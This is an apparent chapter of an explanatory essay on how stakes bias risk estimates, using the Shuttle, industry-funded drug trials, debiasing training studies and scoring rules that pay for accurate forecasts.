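A reviewer who can't wait for outcomes can put the same question to people with less to gain and compare the answers. The cleanest comparison gives everyone the same evidence and assigns their stakes at random, as the auditor experiments did. Outside the laboratory, people with different stakes usually also know different things, so a gap between their estimates may not be due to bias.

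Feynman reported four estimates of the chance that the Space Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and the managers above them said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The independent engineer's estimate was the highest, as one would expect if the insiders' stakes had influenced theirs, but Rocketdyne's engineers may also have known more about their engines. Neither Shuttle loss began in a main engine, so the losses don't show which estimate was closest.

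Drug trials offer a much larger sample, because companies pay for many trials of their own products while universities and governments pay for others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others.

| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
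|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 studies without company funding find a product effective, about 64 in every 100 company-funded studies do. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions, and very low for harms.

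Cochrane's standard checks for poor methods did not explain the gap. Company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who checks only whether a trial followed good procedure can therefore miss the bias.

### How an accurate trial can favour its sponsor

A company can get a favourable result by choosing a weak comparator, the treatment against which it tests its drug. Suppose a new drug lowers a symptom score by 10 points, an old drug by 7 and the best existing drug by 10. A trial against the old drug will show a 3-point advantage, and a trial against the best one will show none. A higher dose can also favour the company's drug. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites a study of trials with unequal doses, in which the sponsor's drug usually had the higher one. *The Impact of Industry Funding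 on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports that, among 157 recent trials, company-funded ones were more likely to use a placebo or no comparator at all.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when the comparator is fair. If two drugs are equally good and researchers run ten trials, chance will put each drug ahead in about five. If the maker of one drug publishes only the trials in which its drug came out ahead, readers will see that drug win every time, even though all the published numbers are accurate.

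A company may also pay for more trials of drugs that really are better, which would produce Cochrane's result without any bias. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

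Across all the pairs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Because the drugs in each pair were the same, this figure can't be explained by companies testing better drugs or choosing weaker comparators, though they tended to do both. The differences in dose, trial length and patients that Oostrom could measure didn't explain it either. Most of the effect arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The effect was smaller among trials that researchers had registered publicly before they began, a step that makes it harder for a bad result to go unnoticed.

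Dividing trials only into "industry" and "independent" can hide a bias. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials comparing a statin, a type of cholesterol drug, with another drug. Company-funded trials as a whole were not clearly more likely to favour the drug under test. But among the 95 company-funded trials, the odds of a favourable result were about 20 times higher when that drug's maker had paid. The estimate is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 4 to 93), but the pattern makes sense because rival companies want opposite results, so their biases can cancel when a reviewer groups them together.

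Unsponsored studies aren't a neutral benchmark either. Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, notes that selective reporting also affects trials with no commercial involvement, and an academic's career may benefit from a striking result. In animal research on statins, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in studies without company funding, the opposite of the usual pattern. Company-funded studies still drew favourable conclusions somewhat more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28).

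These comparisons show that results vary with the stake, but they don't show what anyone believed. Someone at a company might withhold a trial with bad results to protect sales, or might sincerely decide that the trial was flawed and not worth publishing.

### Private and public estimates

If an engineer puts the chance of failure at 4% on a release form but at 10% in a private notebook on the same day, the form misreports what the engineer believes. A reviewer can look for such gaps by comparing official estimates with internal documents or with estimates given confidentially. People's actions can also suggest a gap, for example if a manager calls a failure very unlikely but has quietly set aside money for a recall.

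An estimate can be biased even if there is no gap, because people who sincerely believe a biased figure will repeat it in private, as the agents in the company-sale experiments seem to have done. So a gap is evidence of strategic misreporting, but matching figures could mean that the estimate is unbiased, that its author is sincerely biased, or that the author doesn't trust the promise of confidentiality.

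NASA had a gap of this kind during the Apollo programme. It hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely, and General Electric put it at less than 5%. A former NASA official quoted in IEEE Spectrum said the agency's head feared the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if made public and disbanded the effort. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, writes that people at NASA believed the analysis, but the programme's head of reliability called such work "garbage". People in an organisation can privately disagree, so a reviewer has to match each public estimate to the people who endorsed it.

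The hidden figure isn't necessarily the accurate one, either. Apollo lost no astronauts in space, so the 5% estimate was probably much too low, unless engineers made the missions safer because of the warning.

Regulators' files allow a similar check on drug companies. In one trial, the antipsychotic iloperidone did better than a placebo but, the US Food and Drug Administration reported, significantly worse than an existing drug, ziprasidone, on most comparisons. The journal article left out the worse result, according to *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*. This is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a gap between two groups of trials, because the missing comparison came from the same trial as the published result.

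The evidence is less clear for the Shuttle managers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reports Feynman's view that the agency had either intentionally misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the managers who approved Challenger's launch sincerely thought they were following the rules. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* summarises her case and notes that the key decision-makers still defended their judgement after the accident. But people who had knowingly taken a bad risk would also have reason to defend it. A private estimate from before the launch would be much better evidence of what they believed.

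### Definitions and thresholds that move

A reviewer should also check whether anyone changed the question, the evidence or the limit after seeing an unwelcome result. Feynman found a clear example in the turbine blades of the Shuttle's main engines. NASA had started from a rule used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft. Two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine being certified, and a cracked blade counted as a failure.

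Then engineers found cracks, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA's new rule limited the blades to 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety factor of two and let blades run for as long as it had taken one to crack. (Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.) Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

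Feynman accepted that the last change might be justified. If cracks grow slowly, inspectors can find them between flights and replace the blades before they break. The FAA was considering an allowance for this, but only for well-tested materials and carefully analysed engines, and the Shuttle's engines didn't qualify. A change made after the results are known is a reason to examine the argument for it closely, but that argument may be good.

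The evidence behind an estimate can change in the same way. The Wiggins study found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 times. According to IEEE Spectrum, the committee overseeing the study decided to assume 1 in 1,000 for each Shuttle booster, because some of the data came from motors that were 10 to 20 years old. The age of the motors is a fair reason to lower the figure somewhat, but not by a factor of 17 to 29. Feynman thought that special care might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

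An estimate that exactly matches a target is also suspicious. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer told Congress that the risk was 1 in 100,000 "and that is our design objective". Similarly, a company with a 5% limit might have many estimates between 4% and 5% and hardly any between 5% and 6%. This can happen innocently if engineers keep improving a device until it passes, so the reviewer needs to check whether the device changed or only the estimate did.

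The most direct check is to apply the old definition to the new results and report both answers. Another is to list every change and see whether any of them made the product harder to approve. If all of them made approval easier, they are less likely to be honest corrections. This is weak evidence of insincerity when people change a rule openly and give their reasons, because they may well believe those reasons. Hiding the change or giving it a false date is much better evidence of strategic misreporting.

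### When a charge of motive is only an accusation

People who know about motivated bias can accuse anyone they disagree with of it. NASA's managers needed the Shuttle to look safe so that Congress would keep funding it, but a critic could reply that the engineers wanted it to look dangerous so that nobody could blame them for an accident. In arguments about AI, some people say that developers play down the dangers to protect their profits, and others say that people who study those dangers would lose status if the dangers turned out to be small. Both claims could be true, but we can't use either to work out how large the danger is.

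A reader who disregards the engineer's 4% because the engineer has a stake in it should go back to what they thought before seeing that figure. Disregarding the 4% gives them no reason to believe 10%. They still have to look at the test results and the reasoning, which may be sound even if the person presenting them has a lot to gain.

Anyone who claims that a motive has biased an estimate should support the claim with a prediction that could turn out wrong. They should say which way the stake pushes the estimate before checking the errors, since most people have several stakes and it's easy to pick one that fits afterwards. They should also apply the same test to people on their own side. The drug trials meet this standard fairly well, because different companies tested the same drugs and the results tended to favour whichever company had paid. If a dispute is about an event that has never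 happened, there are no past errors to check, but we can still check whether people's estimates change when their stake does, or whether they say something different in private.

The charge that the Shuttle's engineers exaggerated the danger to protect themselves fails this test. If they had, their estimate should have been too high, but NASA's later analysis suggests that it was about ten times too low. The managers' estimate was also too low, as we would expect given their stake, and by far more than hidden hazards can explain. Motivated bias is a good explanation for the managers' figure, though they may still have believed it.

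## Training and warning estimators

The easiest response to a suspected bias is to train the estimators or warn them. An hour of training can make forecasts measurably more accurate, and one good session can reduce some cognitive biases for months. But most people in these studies had nothing to gain from a particular answer. When researchers warned people who did, the warning made no difference.

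### What calibration training consists of

In calibration training, people practice stating how sure they are. They answer questions whose answers the trainer knows. For each question, they either give an answer and the probability that it is right, or give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The trainer reveals the answers quickly, so trainees can see how often they were right when they said they were 90% sure. Courses may also teach base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. The engineer in the release case would learn to start from the 3 failures in 30 earlier launches before considering how the new device differs.

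Here is how a trainer might score five 90% ranges:

| Question | Trainee's 90% range | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of Mount Everest, in metres | 8,000 to 9,000 | 8,849 | Inside |
| Year the Eiffel Tower opened | 1895 to 1910 | 1889 | Outside: answer is lower |
| Bones in an adult human body | 180 to 250 | 206 | Inside |
| Average distance to the Moon, in kilometres | 150,000 to 300,000 | 384,400 | Outside: answer is higher |
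| Year Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* | 1840 to 1870 | 1859 | Inside |

Three of the five ranges contain the answer, or 60%. A well-calibrated trainee would do this badly about 8% of the time by luck, so five questions prove little, but 30 out of 50 would almost certainly mean that the ranges are too narrow. The two misses fall on opposite sides, which suggests an error of width and not of direction. The trainee should give wider ranges. (Someone could reach 90% by giving absurdly wide ranges for nine questions and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth, so the trainer should look at the widths too.)

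Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that instruction alone is the cheapest but least effective way to reduce bias, whereas several studies had found that feedback improves calibration. A computer can provide that feedback. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, developed a calibration game to train its staff and then released it to the public (*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*).

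People who are well calibrated on one subject may not be on another. Weather forecasters state accurate probabilities of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge, as Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues point out in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). An engineer who has practised on general-knowledge questions about mountains and monuments might still be overconfident about devices.

### An hour of training in forecasting tournaments

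Chang and colleagues tested training in the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers received 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, and chose which to answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or none. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. Volunteers earned up to $250 for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, but could see how they ranked within their group.

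The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and its result (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). In an example from *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a forecaster gives one outcome 75% and the other 25%, and the first occurs, so the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

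| Tournament year | Forecasters, untrained / trained | Average Brier score, untrained | Average Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 / 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 / 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 / 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 / 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Trained forecasters did better every year, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference in any year. The improvement was small, but good for an hour's work. For a forecaster who gives the same probability to the correct answer on every two-option question, going from a score of 0.42 to 0.38 would mean raising that probability from 54% to 56%.

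It isn't clear which lessons helped. In the first year, another 113 people took a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and they improved by 11%. In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters which principles they had used. Forecasts that drew on comparable past cases were the most accurate, but the forecasters chose when to use that principle, so something else about those forecasts may explain the result.

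In the first and third years, training seems to have helped partly because trained forecasters made more forecasts per question. An engineer who gives a single estimate before a launch has no chance to revise it, so training might help less.

These forecasters also had little reason to prefer one answer to another. Someone predicting a Russian missile test gains from being right, whether or not the test takes place. Brier scores also don't show the direction of a person's bias. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that doesn't happen gets the same score whether they hoped for it or feared it. Chang and colleagues report that training reduced overconfidence, but we can't tell from this whether it would reduce bias caused by a stake in the outcome.

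### A single session against several biases

Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce particular biases in one sitting. They randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. The video explained three biases and suggested ways to avoid them. The game led players to make the same errors, then showed each player how biased their choices had been and gave them more practice.

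The first experiment covered three biases: confirmation bias, explaining people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation, and believing oneself less biased than other people. The second covered three others, including anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number one considers). About 240 people completed the training in each experiment, and about 80% of them took a further test two or three months later.

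Just after training, bias scores in the two experiments had fallen by 46% and 32% among people who played the game, and by 19% and 26% among those who watched the video. At the later test, the reductions were 35% and 24% for the game, and about 20% in both experiments for the video. These are large changes for a single session. But everyone received some training, so the experiments can't show how much people would have improved just from taking similar tests again.

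The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases. In the first experiment, scores on a test of this knowledge rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game. But the game reduced the biases themselves much more. Testing whether students can name a bias may therefore be a poor way to measure whether they will avoid it.

### Whether training carries over to later decisions

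People may behave better on a test because they know what it is testing. To avoid this, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) trained business students with the detective game and had their teachers separately set a case without connecting it to the game (*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*). In the case, a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. Racing looks attractive if engine failure is unlikely, but comparing two graphs shows that failure is almost certain in the cold.

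Of the 108 students who hadn't yet trained, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The paper's abstract reports a 29% reduction, but the relative reduction from 72.2% to 58.8% is 19%.

The students picked their own training dates, so those who trained early may already have been better decision makers. They scored slightly higher on a short test of careful thinking. The researchers adjusted for this difference and also ran a comparison limited to the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case. In this group, 48.0% of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who had not yet trained. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though only random assignment could rule it out.

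The result is encouraging because people are tempted to read the evidence in this case favourably. But the students didn't own a racing team, so they would have lost nothing by withdrawing.

More recent studies have tested professionals and longer courses. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained 116 students and 56 analysts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment. The training, a lecture and a group exercise on the racing case, took about 40 minutes. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, but after training the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The study had no untrained group, and it tested how people check hypotheses rather than how accurately they estimate risks. The analysts had already finished their national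 assessment before the training, so it couldn't have improved that assessment.

Longer teaching may have larger effects. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, studied 397 undergraduates, comparing those in critical thinking classes with those in other philosophy classes. The critical thinking classes greatly reduced errors such as treating a correlation as proof of a cause, and the benefit lasted at least 16 months. These errors are again cognitive biases, and the students had no particular answer to defend.

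### Why warnings fail

The lawsuit experiments tested people who did have a stake. Babcock and Loewenstein warned some of the litigants about self-serving bias, but those litigants expected it only in the other side. The warning didn't change their predictions or make them settle more often.

A plaintiff who takes the warning to mean that only the defendant is biased has no reason to ask for less and a new reason to dismiss the defendant's offer, so the warning could even make a dispute harder to settle. The experiment didn't find that settlement became less common, but this reaction would explain why it didn't become more common.

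Experience may not make estimators aware of their bias either. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants could discover their bias only by going to trial many times and repeatedly doing worse than they expected, and that even then they would probably blame the judges. Similarly, an engineer whose devices keep failing more often than forecast can blame the suppliers.

Engineers who accept that they are biased won't necessarily make more accurate estimates, because they still don't know how far to move them. The agents in the company-sale experiments admitted to some bias but put it at a fraction of its apparent size. Among the risk analysts and students, Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no link between how much a person's belief in their own objectivity fell after training and how much their confirmation bias fell.

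Warnings also fail when people have no stake in the outcome. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which psychologists told people about hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, and urged them to try harder, but the bias remained. This makes it less likely that the litigants ignored the warning only because they wanted to win.

### A direct test on estimators with a stake

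To find out whether calibration training reduces motivated bias, researchers would have to vary both the training and the stake. They could adapt the company-sale experiment by training half of the agents, then randomly assigning every agent to the buyer or the seller and giving them all the same information. Each agent would privately state a best estimate of the company's value and a 90% range, and would earn money for accuracy.

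In the original experiment, the gap between the estimates of sellers' and buyers' agents was $7.8 million. The gap should be smaller among trained agents if training reduces their bias toward their own side. If training only corrects their tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, they will give wider ranges but the gap will stay about the same.

A test inside a company would be more realistic. The company could train a random half of its engineers and have all of them estimate failure rates for its own devices and for competitors' devices. It could then check whether the trained engineers had become less optimistic about the company's own devices in particular.

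None of the training studies described above tested calibration training on people with a stake in the estimate. The lawsuit experiments come closest, since their participants had money or grades at stake. In those experiments, a warning did not reduce bias but an instruction to list the weaknesses of one's own case did, though neither was calibration training. Calibration training could plausibly help somewhat, since people who habitually start from base rates have less room to choose convenient evidence. But an engineer with a stake might learn to use base rates and then choose a convenient set of past devices to calculate them from.

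### When training is worth buying

Training is worth buying when many people in an organisation make frequent estimates and soon learn the results. Morewedge and colleagues note that a game or video costs money to produce but little to extend to more people. The buyer should choose practice with feedback over a lecture, and ask for questions that resemble the organisation's own work.

Better ranges are useful only if someone acts on them. Suppose training leads the engineer to keep a best estimate of 4% but widen the range from 3–4.9% to 2–9%. If the company bases its decision only on the best estimate, it will still release the device. If its rule requires the top of the range to be below 5%, it will have to delay the release. But the engineer then gains by keeping the range narrow, and may do so despite knowing that it should be wider.

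Training is a poor choice for a single high-stakes estimate, because there will be no record to show whether it worked. It also can't fix strategic misreporting, because an engineer who privately believes 10% but writes 4% already knows what 10% means.

When training fails against motivated bias, the estimator improves on practice questions but keeps making one-sided errors about their own organisation's products. Suppose an engineer estimates the failure rates of 20 of the company's devices before training and another 20 afterwards:

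| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions with the answer inside the 90% range | 28 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Company devices with the failure rate inside the 90% range | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Company devices with the failure rate above the range | 11 | 7 |
| Company devices with the failure rate below the range | 1 | 0 |
| Average signed error, mean of ln(actual / estimate) | 0.41 | 0.41 |

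The engineer's ranges have become wider, so more of them contain the true failure rate. But the devices still fail about 50% more often than the engineer estimates, and the seven ranges that still miss are all too optimistic. To notice this, the company has to keep the estimates from before the training and score the estimates for its own products separately from the answers to the practice questions.

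## Paying for accuracy and holding estimators to account

A warning doesn't change the engineer's stake in the estimate. A company can instead try to outweigh that stake by paying for accurate estimates or by requiring estimators to explain their estimates to someone. Under some payment formulas, people with no other interest in the answer do best by reporting honestly. But a fairly small gain from a release is enough to outweigh these payments, and they don't correct the bias of an engineer who sincerely believes a biased figure. Having to explain an estimate can make it more or less accurate, depending largely on who asks for the explanation.

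### A penalty that rewards honesty

A scoring rule rewards or penalises a stated probability according to what happens afterwards. The quadratic scoring rule charges the engineer

penalty = s × (q − x)²

where q is the reported probability of failure, x is 1 if the device fails and 0 if it doesn't, and s is a sum of money that sets the size of the penalties. The Brier score from the forecasting tournaments is the same rule without the money. (It counts both outcomes, so it comes out twice as large.)

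If the engineer believes the probability of failure is p, the expected penalty is

p × s(1 − q)² + (1 − p) × sq² = s(q − p)² + sp(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the engineer pays least on average by reporting p. Here are the penalties for an engineer who believes 10%, with s set at $1 million:

| Reported probability | Penalty if the device fails | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
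|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $640,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $810,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 5% | $902,500 | $2,500 | $92,500 |
| 1% | $980,100 | $100 | $98,100 |

Squaring the error matters because, if the company charged in proportion to the gap between q and x, an engineer who believed the device had a 10% chance of failing would do best to report 0%, since it will probably not fail.

### What a stake does to the best report

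Now suppose that each extra percentage point of reported risk costs the engineer $1,000, perhaps because it reduces a bonus. Write B for the loss per unit of reported risk, where one unit is the whole distance from 0% to 100%, so that B is $100,000. The engineer's expected cost becomes

s(q − p)² + sp(1 − p) + Bq

As q rises, this cost changes at the rate 2s(q − p) + B. The cost is lowest where that rate is zero, which gives

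best report = p − B/(2s)

If s is $1 million, B/(2s) is 0.05, so an engineer whose honest estimate is 10% does best by reporting 5%. If the formula gives a negative number, the best report is zero. Doubling the penalty scale or halving the stake halves the distortion. For someone who gains from a high figure, B is negative and the best report is above p.

A reader who knew B and s could add back the missing five points. But B includes everything the engineer could lose by reporting a higher figure, such as a manager's goodwill, so nobody can work out B from a contract.

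The rule in the release case creates a different kind of stake, because the engineer gains only if the report is below 5%. For an engineer whose true estimate is 10%, reporting just under 5% adds about s × 0.05² to the expected penalty, or about $2,500 when s is $1 million. If the release is worth $10,000 to the engineer, misreporting yields an expected net gain of about $7,500.

More generally, an engineer who gains G from a release does better by reporting just under a threshold t whenever G is larger than s(p − t)². With G at $10,000, this holds for every belief from 5% up to 15%. Engineers with beliefs in that range would all submit the same figure, so a reader couldn't recover their beliefs even if they knew exactly what each engineer had to gain.

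The company could raise the penalties, but s would have to exceed $4 million to make misreporting unprofitable for the engineer who believes 10%. If that engineer reported honestly and the device failed, they would owe $3.24 million. Even then, an engineer who believed 6% would lose only about $400 by reporting just under 5%. In practice, a company can't charge an employee nearly as much as $3.24 million. With s at $10,000, the engineer who believes 10% loses $25 by reporting 5% instead. Shrinking the stake, for instance by dropping a launch bonus, is usually cheaper, although the agents in the company-sale experiments favored their own side even on flat pay.

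### Failures that come too late to score

These calculations assume that somebody eventually learns the outcome and charges the penalty. For rare failures, that may take longer than the estimator's career. If an engineer believes a device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and expects to leave in five years, then by that estimate there is a 99.5% chance the engineer will leave before it fails.

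The quadratic rule is also a very weak incentive at small probabilities. With s at $1 million, reporting 1 in 10,000 when one believes 1 in 1,000 adds 81 cents to the expected penalty. A NASA manager who privately believed that 1 in 100 Shuttle flights would end in disaster, but reported 1 in 100,000, would have raised their expected penalty by about $100 a flight. That manager would have paid about $100 less than an honest colleague on each of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, and about $20,000 more when Challenger was lost.

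A logarithmic scoring rule bases the penalty on the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so it is much harsher on people who call something nearly impossible and turn out to be wrong. With the same s, it would raise the cost of reporting 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 from 81 cents to about $1,400. But the engineer still owes the extra penalty only if the device fails, so the rule doesn't help if the engineer will be gone by then.

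If an engineer reports a 10% chance that a device will fail in its first year and the company cancels the launch, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. If the company fines people only for estimates it can check, the engineer has a reason to block the release, since a cancelled device can't lead to a fine. If it pays bonuses only for estimates it can check, the engineer has a reason to get the device released. The company can avoid this by scoring a prediction about something it will observe either way, such as how many of 200 units will fail a stress test next month, though this works only as well as the stress test predicts failures in use.

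### Whether people understand the payment

People often misreport their beliefs even when they have no stake in the answer and the scoring rule is designed to reward honesty. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a version of the quadratic rule that pays in chances of winning a prize. Economists favour this version because anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report honestly, even if they dislike risk.

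In the experiment, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn and not a blue one. Before seeing any other evidence, they had to report how likely red was, so the right answer was simply the number they had just read. They could win $8. A student who knew that the chance of red was 80% faced choices like these:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
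|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When students could see these payoffs, 41.5% of their reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% among students who knew only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning. For urns with a chance other than 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%. The wrong reports tended towards 50%, and some students said they liked having a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened.

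A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the errors, but only to 32.5% of reports. Students in another group began without knowing the payoffs and learned them gradually from the results of each round. Their reports became less accurate as they learned them.

A squared penalty is almost flat near the honest answer, so misreporting by 10 percentage points lowers a student's chance of winning by only one percentage point, and the engineer loses little by reporting 5% instead of 10%. No student in this experiment preferred red or blue, but a small preference for playing safe was still enough to change their reports. The same preference would push an estimate of 10% upwards, so a company that introduces this kind of payment could find some engineers overstating the risk to hedge and others understating it to get the device released.

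Danz and colleagues show that hiding the payment formula helps. Only one of the 60 students who didn't see it asked for the details. An engineer with a release at stake would have much more reason to ask.

A flat fee sometimes works about as well as paying for accuracy. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, compared a flat fee with two kinds of accuracy pay among 470 people recruited online. On questions with known probabilities, such as the roll of a die, the three groups were equally accurate on average, though less-educated participants did better with accuracy pay. On questions about facts, people paid for accuracy were less likely to answer exactly 50%, which suggests that some people on the flat fee had not bothered to think.

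### Experiments in which pay reduced bias

Paying for accuracy has reduced several biases that do involve a preference. One is the fading of bad news, which Zimmermann (2020) found in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* after giving people feedback on an intelligence test. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) notes that people with poor scores were more likely to say they couldn't recall their results, even though there were only three things to remember and saying so earned them less. But Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

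Paying for accuracy also brought political forecasts closer together. In the week before Argentina's October 2023 presidential election, Marino Fages (*Motivated Forecasts*, 2024) asked 1,162 students and former students to predict inflation, unemployment and exchange rates under each possible winner. Everyone had a chance at one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could earn extra chances by forecasting the economy accurately, and the other half by accurately forecasting unrelated things such as football results.

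People expected a better economy under the candidate they preferred, mostly because they were too pessimistic about the others. The difference between their forecasts for different candidates was smaller when they were paid for accurate economic forecasts. Marino Fages also told half of the participants the current inflation rate and other indicators. This made forecasts less scattered but didn't reduce the difference between candidates. Training might similarly widen an engineer's ranges without moving their centre.

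Businesses may also respond to payment for accuracy. Healy's (2025) lecture slides on experimental economics, *ExpEcon Methods*, describe work by Nicholas Bloom, Mihai Codreanu and Robert Fletcher in which firms predicted their own future revenue and earned money if the prediction was within 10%. Higher payments reduced overconfidence. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a company assessing itself, because a firm's managers have plenty of reasons to expect good sales. But the firms made their predictions for researchers, so they didn't have to persuade a bank or an investor.

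Healy asks what guess such a payment encourages. Suppose a firm sees a 60% chance of earning $10 million and a 40% chance of earning $20 million. Its average expectation is $14 million, but that guess would never win the prize, so the firm should say $10 million. The payment rewards naming the range where earnings are most likely to fall, which is a poor guide to the average and doesn't show how likely a bad result is.

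### Experiments in which it did not

Much larger incentives for accuracy have failed elsewhere. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people were worse at identifying a pattern flashed on a screen if it carried a one in three chance of an electric shock or, in later versions, a loss of money. Their answers did not affect whether the shock came, so they had nothing to gain by denying what they saw.

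The researchers varied the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, people with more to earn took longer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate and their wishful thinking did not decline.

In the fourth experiment, people could look for as long as they liked, so extra effort could get them better evidence. Higher pay did reduce wishful thinking here, specifically among those who worked harder and became more accurate.

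Other attempts to reduce bias by paying for accuracy have also failed. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study in which rewards of up to $50 did not eliminate football fans' excessive optimism about their own team, and another in which paying debaters for accuracy had no detectable effect on how far they persuaded themselves of the side they argued. The debaters resemble the agents in the company-sale experiments, whose private valuations stayed far apart despite a reward for accuracy.

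A reward for accuracy can even create overconfidence. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018) showed people two striped patches and asked which had the stronger contrast. After choosing, participants learned whether they could win €1, could lose €1, or had nothing at stake. They then rated their confidence in their choice from 50% to 100%.

Under the payment rule, people did best by reporting their true confidence. The computer drew a number between 50 and 100. If the number was higher than the person's stated confidence, their payment depended on a lottery with that percentage chance of success. Otherwise, it depended on whether their choice had been right. Someone who is 75% sure should want the lottery only when it offers better than a 75% chance, so they should say 75%.

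In the first experiment, with 24 people, the chance of winning €1 raised stated confidence by about 2 percentage points, and the chance of losing €1 lowered it by about the same amount. People learned the stakes only after they had chosen an answer, so the money couldn't have affected how often they were right. Three further experiments found the same pattern. Both kinds of stake also made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even though the prospect of winning made their overall level of confidence less accurate.

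Lebreton's participants were already overconfident, so the threat of a loss brought their confidence closer to the truth. This suggests that a company should fine people for bad estimates instead of giving them bonuses for good ones. The evidence is thin, though, since a 2-point shift in a judgement about stripes may not carry over to a safety estimate that takes a month. A threatened loss can also encourage denial, as it did in the shock experiments. The results may differ because Lebreton's participants lost money for being wrong, whereas in the shock experiments the feared event itself did the harm, as a recall would for an engineer who is afraid of one.

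### Why the results differ

Paying for accuracy can make people report what they already believe, and it can make them work harder to find out what is true. It has no direct effect on someone who has read all the evidence in a biased way and trusts the result. If the engineer has come to believe the probability is 4%, the quadratic rule rewards reporting 4%.

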